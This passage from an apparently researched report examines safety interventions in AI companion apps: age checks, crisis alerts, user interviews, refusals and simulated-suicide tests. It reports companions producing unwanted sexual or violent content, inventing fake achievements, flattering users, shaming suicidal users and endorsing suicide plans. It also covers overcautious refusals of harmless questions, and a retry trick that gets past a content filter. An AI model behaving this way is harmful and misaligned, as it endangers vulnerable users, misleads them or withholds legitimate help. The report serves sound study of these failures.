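Alerting a parent is near the severe end of that scale, and OpenAI reserves these alerts for limited high-risk situations. A system that wrongly flags some users can also miss clear cases, and these alerts seem to do so. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, an American child-advocacy group. On an account linked to a parent, a tester posing as a 13-year-old described past self-harm and a wish to go further. On another account, the tester spoke of making a plan to end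 it. No parent received an alert, even after an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. The tests don't show whether the classifier missed the danger or the threshold for an alert was too high.

A company's incentives may not match the costs in the formula. A missed suicide can bring bad publicity and a lawsuit, while a wrongly flagged user mostly feels insulted and perhaps cancels. Companies are therefore likely to set lower thresholds than their users would choose, at least for interventions that cost the company little.

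### Guessing a user's age

Age checks are based on an account instead of a message. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicts age from how long an account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. When the system is unsure, OpenAI defaults to the more restricted experience. By setting the threshold this way, OpenAI accepts more false positives among adults in order to miss fewer children.

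Since August 2026 the restricted version has been called ChatGPT for Teens. It blocks romantic and sexual role-play, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the model should not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. Being mistaken for a teenager is a nuisance for an adult who uses ChatGPT for homework help, but an adult with a romantic companion loses the companion until they prove their age.

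OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, says that a changed prediction can move an adult's account into the teen version after months of normal use. The account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Adults can then take a live selfie or upload a government ID through Persona, an outside company. The page says the prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate.

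During the rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system was classing some adults as minors. The error rate that has become public is for the opposite mistake, with about 12% of minors classed as adults, according to The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million children. Common Sense Media noted in August 2026 that outsiders still did not know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age.

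Teenagers are far more common than people planning suicide, so a larger share of the flags for being underage would be correct. Ni and Yang put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in July 2025. If 100 million of them were minors and the system wrongly restricted 1% of the 600 million adults (an invented rate, like the earlier ones), about 94% of its flags would be correct, but 6 million adults would still get the teen version.

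Character.AI went further than OpenAI by announcing in October 2025, after several lawsuits, that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. In the meantime, it judged users' ages by the type of character they chose to talk to and limited suspected minors to two hours, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Character choice is a weak signal of age, since many adults like characters from cartoons and school stories.

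The permanent system analyses login information, activity on the platform and third-party signals, and sends some users to Persona. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that in November the system applied only in the United States. In another article, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that some adults were warned they would lose access to chat before the option to verify their age had appeared, though some of them may not have been flagged at all. These adults faced a severe restriction with no way to appeal.

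Anthropic is stricter still, allowing only adults to use Claude, its general-purpose chatbot. According to its *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. The user can get the account back by passing a check with Yoti, another verification company.

### What an identity check collects

Companies have some reason to ask for more than one piece of evidence of a user's age. KGI's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) concludes that no single age signal is sufficient, because each is inaccurate or unavailable for some people. Teenagers also have more reason to cheat when a check blocks them from something they want. But with each added signal, companies collect more data about all users, including adults.

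Companion app users' data is unusually sensitive. A person may have told a chatbot about an affair, a fetish or a suicide attempt under an invented name, and the check asks for a face or a passport. Brigham and colleagues identify the linked exposure of biometric and government-issued identification data as one of the risks in companion apps. A leak that also connected those records to the chats would be much worse than a leak of either alone.

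The companies have taken some precautions. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days of a ChatGPT check, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. Users can cover the number on the document before they upload it. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), Persona keeps Character.AI users' IDs for a week, and Character.AI never has direct access to them. These precautions make a large leak of documents less likely, but users have to trust Persona, a company they didn't choose, to do as it promises.

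Age checks can also be designed to collect less data. Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* says the chat platform will work only with partners that run facial age estimation entirely on the user's device, so face scans don't need to be sent to a vendor's servers. Facial age estimation is still too rough to reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

ChatGPT users who refuse the identity check also give up some privacy. Until Persona confirms their age, OpenAI can keep estimating it from the general topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT.

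## Interviews with long-term users

Researchers have to ask users what it is like to be wrongly flagged, or to have a companion turn sexual and not stop, because a false-positive rate does not capture either experience. Eom and colleagues held the most detailed interviews about harm in November 2025, with 20 adults who had used AI companions for four months to five years. The participants included the Nomi user with the unwanted fetish and the ChatGPT customer with the blue badge.

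### How the study worked

The researchers recruited participants from eight Reddit communities for people with AI companions, such as r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and r/ChatbotRefugees, with the moderators' permission and without paying anyone. Some participants used dedicated apps and others used ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. The companion might be a lover, a friend, a co-writer or several of these at once. The researchers asked participants why they had started, what they got out of it, what worried them about continuing, and how their use had changed. The interviews averaged 44 minutes, according to *Interpersonalized Affordances* (Eom and Renner, 2026), a companion paper on benefits that is almost certainly based on the same 20 interviews.

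Two researchers analysed the transcripts by attaching labels, or codes, to passages. They coded two interviews together to agree on how to use the codes. They then went through the rest, marking anything about harm, reliance, safety interventions, stigma, privacy or responsibility in words close to the participants' own. They grouped the codes under three questions: what harms participants identified, how participants made sense of them, and who participants thought should deal with them. Their approach was abductive, meaning they moved back and forth between the transcripts and existing theory and revised their categories as they went. When the researchers disagreed, they reread the passage and discussed it.

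This is a good way to find out what kinds of experience people have. But the team used a theory that critiques platform power and describes its own paper as explicitly critical of the companies, so it is not very surprising that it classified many of the harms as platform failures. The researchers also treated participants' accounts as authoritative and did not check them against chat logs, which is reasonable for learning how an episode felt but much less so for determining what caused it.

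The study also cannot show how common any experience is, because it interviewed only 20 users and did not choose them at random. A random sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one person with an experience that affects one user in ten, but only an 18% chance if it affects one in a hundred. Even in a random sample, if three of the 20 reported an experience, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

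### Content that came out of nowhere

Eom and colleagues report that unprompted sexual, violent or distressing content was the most pervasive harm their interviewees had experienced. One participant, a Nomi user, deleted the companion after trying for two or three weeks to stop its fetish content. A second participant's companions brought up sexual violence mid-conversation, and the participant had nightmares afterward. A third participant's companion said the user had "unlocked" secret features and achievements that did not exist.

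The researchers treat the invented achievements as gamification that the system added without the user's consent. A simpler explanation is that a language model trained on much writing about games will sometimes start playing one. The user was still misled, but the remedy is different. A company can switch off a rewards scheme it has built, but stopping a model from making one up requires better training or a check on the messages it sends.

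*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 15 heavy users of Replika and 15 of ChatGPT, contains a similar account of nightmares. A 40-year-old woman said that her Replika companion had said something that amounted to sexualized violence. She could not steer it away from the subject, and she had nightmares for a few days. Both studies recruited on Reddit, so the two accounts could conceivably come from one person. However, two other Replika users in the study also described disturbing role-play, which suggests that the problem was not limited to one person. There is also a little evidence that doesn't rest on memory. A Reddit user quoted in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* posted a screenshot of a chatbot describing coercive sexual behaviour and warned others not to read it if accounts of assault distressed them.

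Three cases from other interviews suggest that only some users bring this on themselves without noticing. For *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 users, whom they found mostly through the Chinese social platform RedNote. One had just downloaded an app and exchanged a few sentences with an AI girlfriend when it confessed a strong attraction and said it wanted to "take the next step". The user took this as a push to subscribe. After so few messages, the user could hardly have steered the conversation, and the app had no stored memories that could reinforce a theme, so the likely cause is the model or its persona. However, a person who chooses an AI girlfriend can expect some flirting, though not quite so soon.

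In another of Zhang and Xie's interviews, the user's own settings seem a more likely cause. During a role-played date, a woman was hurt when her companion began chatting happily to someone of the opposite sex who had approached it. She asked it why, decided that her instructions about the character had been vague, and began changing them. Her explanation is plausible, but she relied partly on the chatbot's account of its own behaviour, which is unreliable.

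For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romance with an AI companion as young adults. One of them had chosen a Character.AI character that another user had modelled on a possessive man from a novel. She had not read the novel, and the character's possessiveness surprised her. She wanted the company to filter what such characters say.

Most users in these studies blame the company, and Eom and colleagues describe this as a shared "folk theory" of platform responsibility. Attached users have a personal reason to hold this view, because it lets them be angry about what happened and still love the companion. The woman with the nightmares in *Digital Companionship* told herself that hurtful words came from "programming they don't control", meaning that her Replika was not to blame. Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants also separated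 the companion from the company. The users may well be right, since the company does control the programming, but their agreement is weak evidence about what caused any particular message.

### Safety interventions that felt like punishment

The ChatGPT customer whose conversation OpenAI had rerouted was hurt less by the content of the reply than by the sudden change of tone, the badge, and the loss of control over a paid service. The customer filed a complaint under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which forbids discrimination against disabled people. The customer accused OpenAI of pushing people who discuss sensitive topics into more and more restricted conversations, and called this "digital redlining", after American lenders' refusal to give mortgages in certain neighbourhoods, many of them Black.

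Part of the customer's complaint is that the restrictions build up. In autumn 2025, OpenAI said publicly that it switched models message by message, and the notes that carry signs of danger from one chat to the next came later. The customer could still be right, because in a long conversation the system still has the earlier messages, and they may well influence how it treats the next one.

Testing the other part, unequal treatment, would require comparing how often the system wrongly flags disabled users and everyone else, and OpenAI has published no such figures. A difference would not be surprising, even if nobody intended it, because a person whose illness or disability often comes up in conversation gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake.

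Another participant in the study ran into filters during a harmless conversation about female sexual health. If that description is accurate, the filtering was a mistake, and mistakes like this can keep an adult from getting useful information about her own body.

One participant preferred Google Gemini's static banner, which gives a legal or medical disclaimer without changing the tone of the conversation. Because everyone sees the banner, it singles nobody out, so a false positive does very little harm, but it would probably also do little for someone in danger. Eom and colleagues don't describe anyone who was helped by a safety intervention. However, these interventions were not a main topic of their questions, and a person who got good advice at a bad moment might not have thought to mention it. The interviews are better evidence about the harm from wrong flags than about whether correct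 ones are worth having.

### Dependence and flattery

One participant in the study by Eom and colleagues was generally enthusiastic about AI but wanted researchers to name addiction as a separate harm. A ChatGPT user said "I am not blind" about their emotional dependence on it, which the withdrawal of GPT-4o had made painfully clear. A Kindroid user spent a stressful week trying to get a companion back after an update.

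Two participants called their companions "yes men" that offered criticism only on request. Another worried about "AI-guided delusions" because the chatbot has only what the user tells it and so cannot independently correct a one-sided story.

These users understood the risk and kept using the apps. The researchers conclude that warnings and AI literacy lessons will not be enough. They are probably right about users like these, but the sample would not have included anyone who read a warning and stopped.

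The young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* described some of the same experiences in more alarming forms. One woman's chats grew from two hours to the whole day, and she skipped classes and stopped studying for exams. Another compared life without her companion to drug withdrawal. Four of the 16 at least wondered whether the companion might exist beyond the screen, in this life or the next. One of them was cycling home in tears when he thought he heard something behind him. He pulled over and looked around for a long time, in case it was his companion.

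In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 62 hours of interviews with 30 people from a Chinese-language community, all in ongoing romances with AI. They argue that the chatbot intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in, so the same product can help one person and harm another. This is close to the user-psychology explanation, but companies still bear some responsibility because the amplification comes partly from how effortless they design the relationship to be. Pang and colleagues recommend adding some friction to the relationship.

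Interviews are a poor way to test the idea of amplification, because people describe how they felt at the beginning after they know how things turned out. The idea also fits some harms better than others. Loneliness that deepens into dependence looks like amplification, but it is hard to say what the Nomi companion's fetish was amplifying.

### How people coped

Eom and colleagues identify three ways users dealt with the problems they saw. The first was to regulate themselves. The Nomi user, who had grown up on the Grimms' fairy tales, thought that anything promising to help with everything was a demon, and that you should never give a demon your real name. Another participant kept reminding himself that he was talking to a language model. A third strictly separated themselves from the character they played.

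Users also had to manage stigma. One posted a screenshot of a conversation with a companion and took it down within two hours because of harassment. This user has received threats of death, rape and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and said that a woman on their Discord server was doxxed and got harassing letters at home. A therapist with an AI companion told the researchers that their own support group had called them "double-crazy".

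These threats are among the most serious harms in the study, but they came from strangers, and no change to an app would have prevented them. The researchers argue that stigma makes the app's own risks worse, because people who cannot tell friends about a companion lose an outside perspective and rely more on the app and its forums. That seems plausible, and people in other interview studies also kept their companions secret, but the interviews do not show that secrecy made anyone more dependent.

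Participants were usually resigned about privacy. One felt that it was too late to protect it. Another knew that data collection was a problem on a large scale but personally liked the convenience. A third argued that deepfakes had made blackmail ineffective. Two participants ran language models on their own computers, including one who had said that nobody would ever look at most of the data.

The researchers write that participants who identified harms did not disengage from AI companionship in general, though some did disengage from particular products. The Nomi user deleted the companion, and another participant left Nomi altogether.

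### What happened when they complained

Participants said companies responded poorly to complaints. According to the Nomi user, when people reported a problem on companion forums, the lead developer would tell them they must have said something to set it off, or ask whether they were sure they hadn't wanted it. The company deleted negative posts and blocked people who were only asking questions. The participant who left Nomi did so because its developers "got really confrontational" with people who raised legitimate issues on Discord. The participant with the nightmares got a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, who suggested they had probably tried to jailbreak the app (trick it into ignoring its rules). OpenAI had not replied to the disability complaint after more than a month.

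The study contains only the users' side of these disputes. The participants also spend time in the same few forums, where a shared view of a company can form quickly. Still, their accounts are consistent with how Nomi's maker responded to a journalist about a companion that encouraged suicide, when the company brought up "malicious users". The accounts are also easier to check than claims about how a model works, since emails and support tickets leave a record.

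A company cannot tell from a complaint alone whether the user started the theme, but it could ask the user for permission to check the log. This is less rude and more informative than asking upset customers whether they secretly wanted the content.

### The rules they wanted

Participants wanted some limits on companion apps, but not a ban. One accepted intervention in cases involving suicide or paedophilia, but not guardrails that "neuter the personality" of the companion. Two supported age limits, though one of them objected to OpenAI's plan to use Persona for age checks. A participant who works with teenagers expected them to get around any check.

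Participants expressed a good deal of suspicion about developers' motives. One had noticed that an app with a retry button might refuse a request four times, comply on the fifth, and then resist less afterward. The participant concluded that the developers must know about this and that the restrictions were largely for show.

Chance can produce the same pattern. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and each try is independent, at least one of five tries will succeed about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The accepted reply then becomes part of the conversation and makes the next one easier to get. So a filter that fails after repeated tries doesn't prove bad faith. But any developer could discover this flaw in an afternoon, and the participant has a point that a company that leaves it unfixed has made a choice.

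Eom and colleagues suggest that companies tell users about major model changes, let them appeal disruptive safety interventions and take their data elsewhere, and respond properly to reports of harm. These measures have a practical advantage because no one has to settle first whether the product or the user caused the problem.

### What people gained, and why some left

The same participants also benefited a lot from their companions. Eom and Renner quote people who turned to a chatbot at two in the morning, when they could not ring a friend or a therapist. One had built a social simulator to practise with characters who had different attachment styles. If the participant numbers in the two papers refer to the same people, as they appear to, the ChatGPT customer who felt punished had also found that AI could pull them out of dark places when nothing else could. This helps to explain both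 why the change of tone hurt so much and why a company might worry about that customer.

Benefits were at least as prominent as harms in *Digital Companionship*. All 15 Replika users reported mental health benefits, while about a third of the 30 interviewees described serious distress. Some people reported both, so users can't be divided into those the app helps and those it harms. The woman who had nightmares, for example, has a visible disability and had for years gone out as little as possible. She and her Replika wrote a plan for leaving the house, and she could text it for help while she was out.

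Accounts of benefit need the same caution as accounts of harm. Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought their AI romance had been good for them. One said she took her medication more regularly because of it. Another had stopped his medication and therapy, and counted this as a success because his anxiety had improved. He may be right, but the study had no clinical assessment of him. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), which includes interviews with 18 users, a young woman credited Replika with teaching her not to rush decisions. She also said she no longer saw the need for friends, because "Replika is enough for me".

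The largest gap in the Eom study, as the paper acknowledges, is its coverage of people who have quit. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had ended their relationship with a companion by the time of the study. Some had started it to get through exams or a break-up and no longer needed it. One missed doing things together in person. Among participants generally, lost memories and updates that changed the companion also led to conflicts and breaks. Chen and Hiniker do not list unprompted sexual content among the reasons. Seven participants had broken up with a companion at some point, and five of them went back.

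Teenagers who post about giving up Character.AI tend to sound more regretful. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) quotes one who had spent a whole summer talking to AI instead of getting closer to a real relationship. So the people missing from the Eom interviews probably include some whom the apps harmed badly and others who moved on. Users who got one horrible message in the first week and deleted the app are the hardest to find, because most of these studies looked for people with an established relationship with a chatbot.

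### Does responsibility run inversely to control?

Eom and colleagues conclude that those with less control over a companion bear more of the responsibility. The company decides which model runs, what it remembers, what the safety rules are and whether the companion continues to exist. Users have no say in these decisions but live with the results and often get the blame.

"Responsibility" has two meanings here. If it means bearing the consequences, the claim is true but not very distinctive, because customers bear the consequences when most products fail. If it means having to answer for what went wrong, the claim is more interesting, and the best evidence for it is how companies handled complaints. Companies held the records but asked users, who didn't have them, to explain what had happened. This evidence comes from only a handful of people and doesn't include the companies' accounts.

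The claim also fits some harms better than others. Users have no say in when a company retires a model, and very little control over a theme that keeps coming back after they object. They have more control over flattery, since some participants got franker answers by asking for them. It is hard to say how much control a person has over dependence, and the participants did not seem sure either.

Customers can also leave, which is the usual check on a company that treats them badly. The researchers found that people who were deeply invested in one platform felt most strongly that they had no recourse. Those who were less attached talked about switching, particularly if they could take their conversation history or the companion's specifications with them. The burden therefore depends both on how attached the user is and on what the company controls, including whether users can export anything.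 If the thesis is right, users of apps with a good export function should feel less trapped than equally attached users of apps without one, but the study was not designed to compare products.

Even if the thesis is correct, it does not show that design caused a particular harm. For example, a company may owe a customer a proper answer about a fetish even if the customer's own messages prompted it. Giving users more control does not solve everything either. The two participants who ran models on their own computers could decide when to update or delete a companion, but few users have the skill to do this. And if someone becomes suicidal while talking to a model run at home, there is no company that might notice.

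## Refusals and crisis referrals in interviews and tests

When an app's software detects that a user may be in danger, the chatbot usually declines to discuss the subject, recommends human help, or does both. In interviews, some users described these replies as hurtful. In tests with simulated users, however, companion apps mostly failed to recommend help.

### How refusals feel

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people in the United States: 32 who had used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The paper defines a refusal as any reply that fails to engage with a request in the way the user expected, so a polite change of subject counts. The study excluded romantic and sexual role-play, which matters a good deal to users of companion apps.

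Only 13 of the 32 users had run into a refusal, but all the users and professionals rated examples on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4. Across both groups, the average rating was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects. Most of the examples came from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so a more representative selection might have scored better.

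Several interviewees had triggered a refusal with something harmless. One man said he used to manage a couple of drinks but now a single one makes him tired. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" and less safe, because he no longer knew what would happen to the things he had confided. A woman who used ChatGPT partly as a spiritual guide was thinking about a prayer ritual when it told her, "I can't break curses for you."

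Recommendations to get help also went wrong. A woman with a disability objected to suggestions such as taking a walk outside, which she called ableist and sometimes distressing. She also considered referrals to 988, the American crisis line, a risk because it had once checked her location and she worried that police would turn up for a "welfare check". Her worry is reasonable, since Tang and colleagues note that crisis lines may trace callers and send the police when they think someone is in immediate danger.

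Another man was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped talking to him and told him to seek help. He later decided it had done the right thing and wished he had listened sooner. He lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which he thinks helped him accept the advice. His change of mind is a good reason not to judge an intervention only by how the user feels at the time.

Users disagreed about how refusals should be worded, and some had conflicting preferences of their own. The woman with a disability felt ashamed the first time she got a blunt refusal, but she came to prefer those to gentle ones because she could at least tell that she had set off a rule. She also liked Replika's line, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic", which puts the fault on the app. That line is misleading if the company has decided that the companion should avoid the topic. Saying plainly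 that a rule applies and that the user has done nothing wrong would be just as kind and more honest.

The professionals generally supported referrals, since nobody can predict what a chatbot will tell a suicidal person. One admitted that a bare crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". Another said her own clients get upset when she has to act on a suicide risk, and that some vow never to tell her anything again. The feeling of betrayal may therefore not be unique to chatbots, but she can work on repairing the relationship afterwards, and she doubted that a chatbot could.

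These interviews don't show whether refusals made people more or less likely to get help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to chatbots in a mental health crisis, offers a little more evidence. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", did not call and went to sleep. In all, 16% of respondents went to sleep after the conversation. The paper reasonably treats this as a sign of de-escalation, but some of these people might have gone to sleep anyway.

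### "Abrupt refusal secondary harm"

Ni and Yang have proposed the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for what these users describe. It refers to psychological harm that a chatbot causes by ending an emotional conversation for safety reasons without any transition. The harm is "secondary" because it comes from the intervention rather than the original trouble.

Ni and Yang argue that a person confides in a chatbot because it seems warm and accepting. A scripted warning then interrupts when the person most needs steady attention, and they take it as rejection. The argument draws on attachment theory, which describes how people depend on those who make them feel safe, and on the ethics of psychotherapy, which treats ending therapy without a transition as abandonment.

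Besides this argument, Ni and Yang offer only one case, an anonymous RedNote post whose author had felt "100% unconditional empathy" until a safety warning appeared. They acknowledge this and call the concept a heuristic. The comparison with therapy is also loose. It fits a locked account better than a single refusal, because a chatbot that refuses one message will often answer the next, while a therapist who ends treatment is no longer available.

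Tang and colleagues provide separate evidence that users can experience a refusal as rejection. But people refused during a crisis are already distressed, and nobody has yet measured how much the refusal adds to their distress or how long the effect lasts.

Under the proposed remedy, the Compassionate Completion Standard, the chatbot explains early on that it has safety rules and will say when one applies. If the software later detects danger, the chatbot keeps talking and offers choices, as described earlier. It also explains that the limit comes from its design and not from anything the user did, checks that the user agrees with the plan, and tells them how to resume the conversation.

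Tang's interviewees wanted much of what Ni and Yang propose. One professional suggested asking people which of two crisis services they would rather use, because choosing one is a small step towards contacting it. But Ni and Yang warn that a gentle exit with many steps may keep someone in a dangerous conversation for longer, a risk they call "safety risk drift". They want randomised trials to check this.

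### Reminders that the companion is not human

Some American states require companion apps to give users regular reminders, even when the software has not detected any danger. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires apps to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. This notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Washington and Connecticut require hourly reminders for minors, according to Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. The American Psychological Association also encourages developers to include regular reminders, The State News (2026) reported.

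Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, object to reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot in an opinion paper published in February 2026. They argue that reminders may not work because people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they add that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Confiding builds attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond.

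Their other concern is that reminding users that a companion is not human could distress them. Research on a "bittersweet paradox" finds that users can take comfort from a companion while being sad that it is artificial. A reminder may make a lonely person feel lonelier. In *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026) that, in the worst case, a person might think of suicide as a way to "join" the chatbot. A young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message. That is a good reason for care, but it does not show that a reminder contributed to the death.

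There is strong evidence that people usually know when they are talking to an AI chatbot. In an experiment on political persuasion, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 98% of participants who saw no label knew this. But telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. A notice can therefore have an effect by telling people something they don't already know. For example, a companion app might disclose that the company selects its models partly by how well they keep customers.

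In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores accepts that users know they are talking to an AI, but says they start to treat it like a human anyway. Reminding them is meant to interrupt that process. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users* starts from the same tendency, which researchers first observed in 1966 with the early chatbot ELIZA, and concludes that disclosure alone is not enough.

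Both sides therefore agree about what users know but disagree about the effect of reminding them. A reminder vivid enough to make someone sad might also loosen their attachment. Neither side cites an experiment that gave companion users reminders and measured their attachment and distress over the following weeks.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders that a chatbot is an AI and when to hold them back. They do not want to abolish the reminders. A timer seems a poor way to decide, since it may send one just after someone has confessed to having no friends. People who talk for two hours every night would also get only the notice at the start. Context can make the reminder much easier to hear. The woman whose prayer set off a refusal suggested that the chatbot could say it is an AI, it makes mistakes, and it doesn't want her to be hurt by them.

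### Simulated users in crisis

The tests show the opposite problem. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six suicidal people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with a plan. They ran ten 20-turn conversations for each version on each of eight chatbots, 960 in total. A second language model, GPT-5.4, then flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour and seven kinds of protective behaviour in the replies.

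The eight included Replika and three Character.AI characters: a "Best Friend", a "Therapist" and a "Bully Cheerleader". The other four were general-purpose chatbots.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful flags | Shaming flags per conversation, before the user had a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI "Therapist" | 92.5% | 0.95 |
| Character.AI "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 4.60 |
| Character.AI "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 0.02 |
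| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 0.02 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 0.00 |

When the user had no plan, the companion apps recommended crisis help or provided safety resources in only 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. When the user had a plan, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%. The companions did listen without judgment fairly often, but they also praised plans or helped to develop them. An older test had pointed the same way. Experimenters sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps, and more than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*

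Chatbots could recognise that a user was at risk and still reply badly. In one conversation, a 42-year-old man told the "Therapist" that he sometimes had suicidal thoughts. It replied that it felt "mostly disappointment", mocked his drinking and brought up his wife's double shifts. GPT-5.4 still classified the conversation as one in which the chatbot had recognised the risk. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, but it had about as many conversations with five or more harmful flags as the companion apps did.

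The Character.AI results come close to an experiment on design, because all three characters used the same model and talked to the same simulated people. Changing the character greatly affected shaming but had much less effect on the total number of harmful flags. With users who had a plan, all three characters averaged between 18 and 21 flags. Users who choose a therapist have no reason to expect rudeness, and those who choose a bully can expect some, though hardly in response to a suicidal thought.

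The exact percentages call for some caution because, although six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, the paper reports no check of GPT-5.4's labels against human judgments of the conversations. Two of the six experts also did not accept the original definition of "substituting professional care", the most common harmful flag in companion conversations with users who had a plan. Without that category, the companions would still have about 13 flags per conversation and the general-purpose chatbots about 4, so the gap does not depend on it.

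The companions also seemed to become much worse at recognizing danger once the user had a plan. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, since a chatbot that missed a single mention of a plan could not get full marks for recognition. The simulated users were also written for Singapore and sometimes used Singlish, the local variety of English, which may have affected some models more than others. These limitations do not excuse the worst replies, which came from the live apps. When the widow said she was about to end her life, Replika told her, "Rest when you're ready".

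### When the user turns down help

General-purpose chatbots now routinely recommend help once. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user declines, using 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each conversation began with a suicidal statement, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user kept declining, up to ten times, until the chatbot gave a reply with no recommendation. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

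All the conversations included a recommendation to seek help, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. When users refused, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Chatbots persisted through an average of only 1.26 more refusals when the user expressed an intention to act rather than a passive wish to be dead. Intention had a much larger effect after the change of subject, when it made chatbots far more likely to return to the recommendation.

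In all five pairs of chatbot versions the researchers tested, the newer version gave up sooner. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half. The reason cannot be determined from the study.

How often a chatbot repeats the recommendation is an imperfect measure of how well it supports the user. The Claude models rarely repeated it, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated it almost every time, but after the change of subject it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. Asking whether someone is safe tonight may be more useful than naming helplines again, although a chatbot that switches to asking scores close to zero on this measure. A greater concern is that the chatbots that stopped sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could encourage a lonely person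 to rely on them instead.

Nepal and colleagues say that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Their most useful finding may be that only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was keeping the user from getting it. Repeating the number would not have changed the mind of the woman who feared that 988 would trace her, but asking why she wouldn't call might have led to an option she could accept, such as calling a relative.

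The researchers tested the models directly, without the instructions and safety layers that a finished product adds, and did not test any companion apps. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Replika or Character.AI would respond to a user who refused help. The companions in the Singapore test seldom recommended help, so users would often have had no recommendation to refuse.

### Too much and too little in the same product

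A companion app can intervene too much and too little, sometimes in the same conversation. Replika gives a stock apology when users raise subjects it avoids, but it wished a woman in immediate danger a good rest. In one Character.AI conversation, a content filter interrupted only at turn 18, long after a man had begun to describe a suicide plan. At turn 19 the "Best Friend" character went back to narrating the plan, and the app never gave the man a crisis number.

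Adjusting the threshold for flags cannot fix this by itself. It trades missed cases against false alarms, as the base-rate example showed, but many of these failures came after the software had recognised the danger. A better response at that point could help both groups of users. One of Tang's clinicians asks suicidal clients about any plan, the means to carry it out and earlier attempts, and asks them to rate from one to five how close they are to acting. The answers determine how far she intervenes. A chatbot that asked even one such question could quickly drop the matter with someone who was only gloomy, and do more than give a crisis line number to someone with a plan. However, people who fear the police might not answer truthfully.

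Researchers have tested some features of interventions, but rarely on people in distress. The Singapore study compared the tone of different characters using simulated users, and the study of repeated referrals measured continuity by recording what chatbots do. Neither measured the effects on people. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) tested explanations with 599 real participants, who used an AI that refused often, seldom or never, with or without giving reasons. Those with a strong need for definite answers reacted worse to refusals, which suggests that the user's personality matters as well as the design. But these refusals were meant to avoid factual errors, which is very different from refusing someone comfort.

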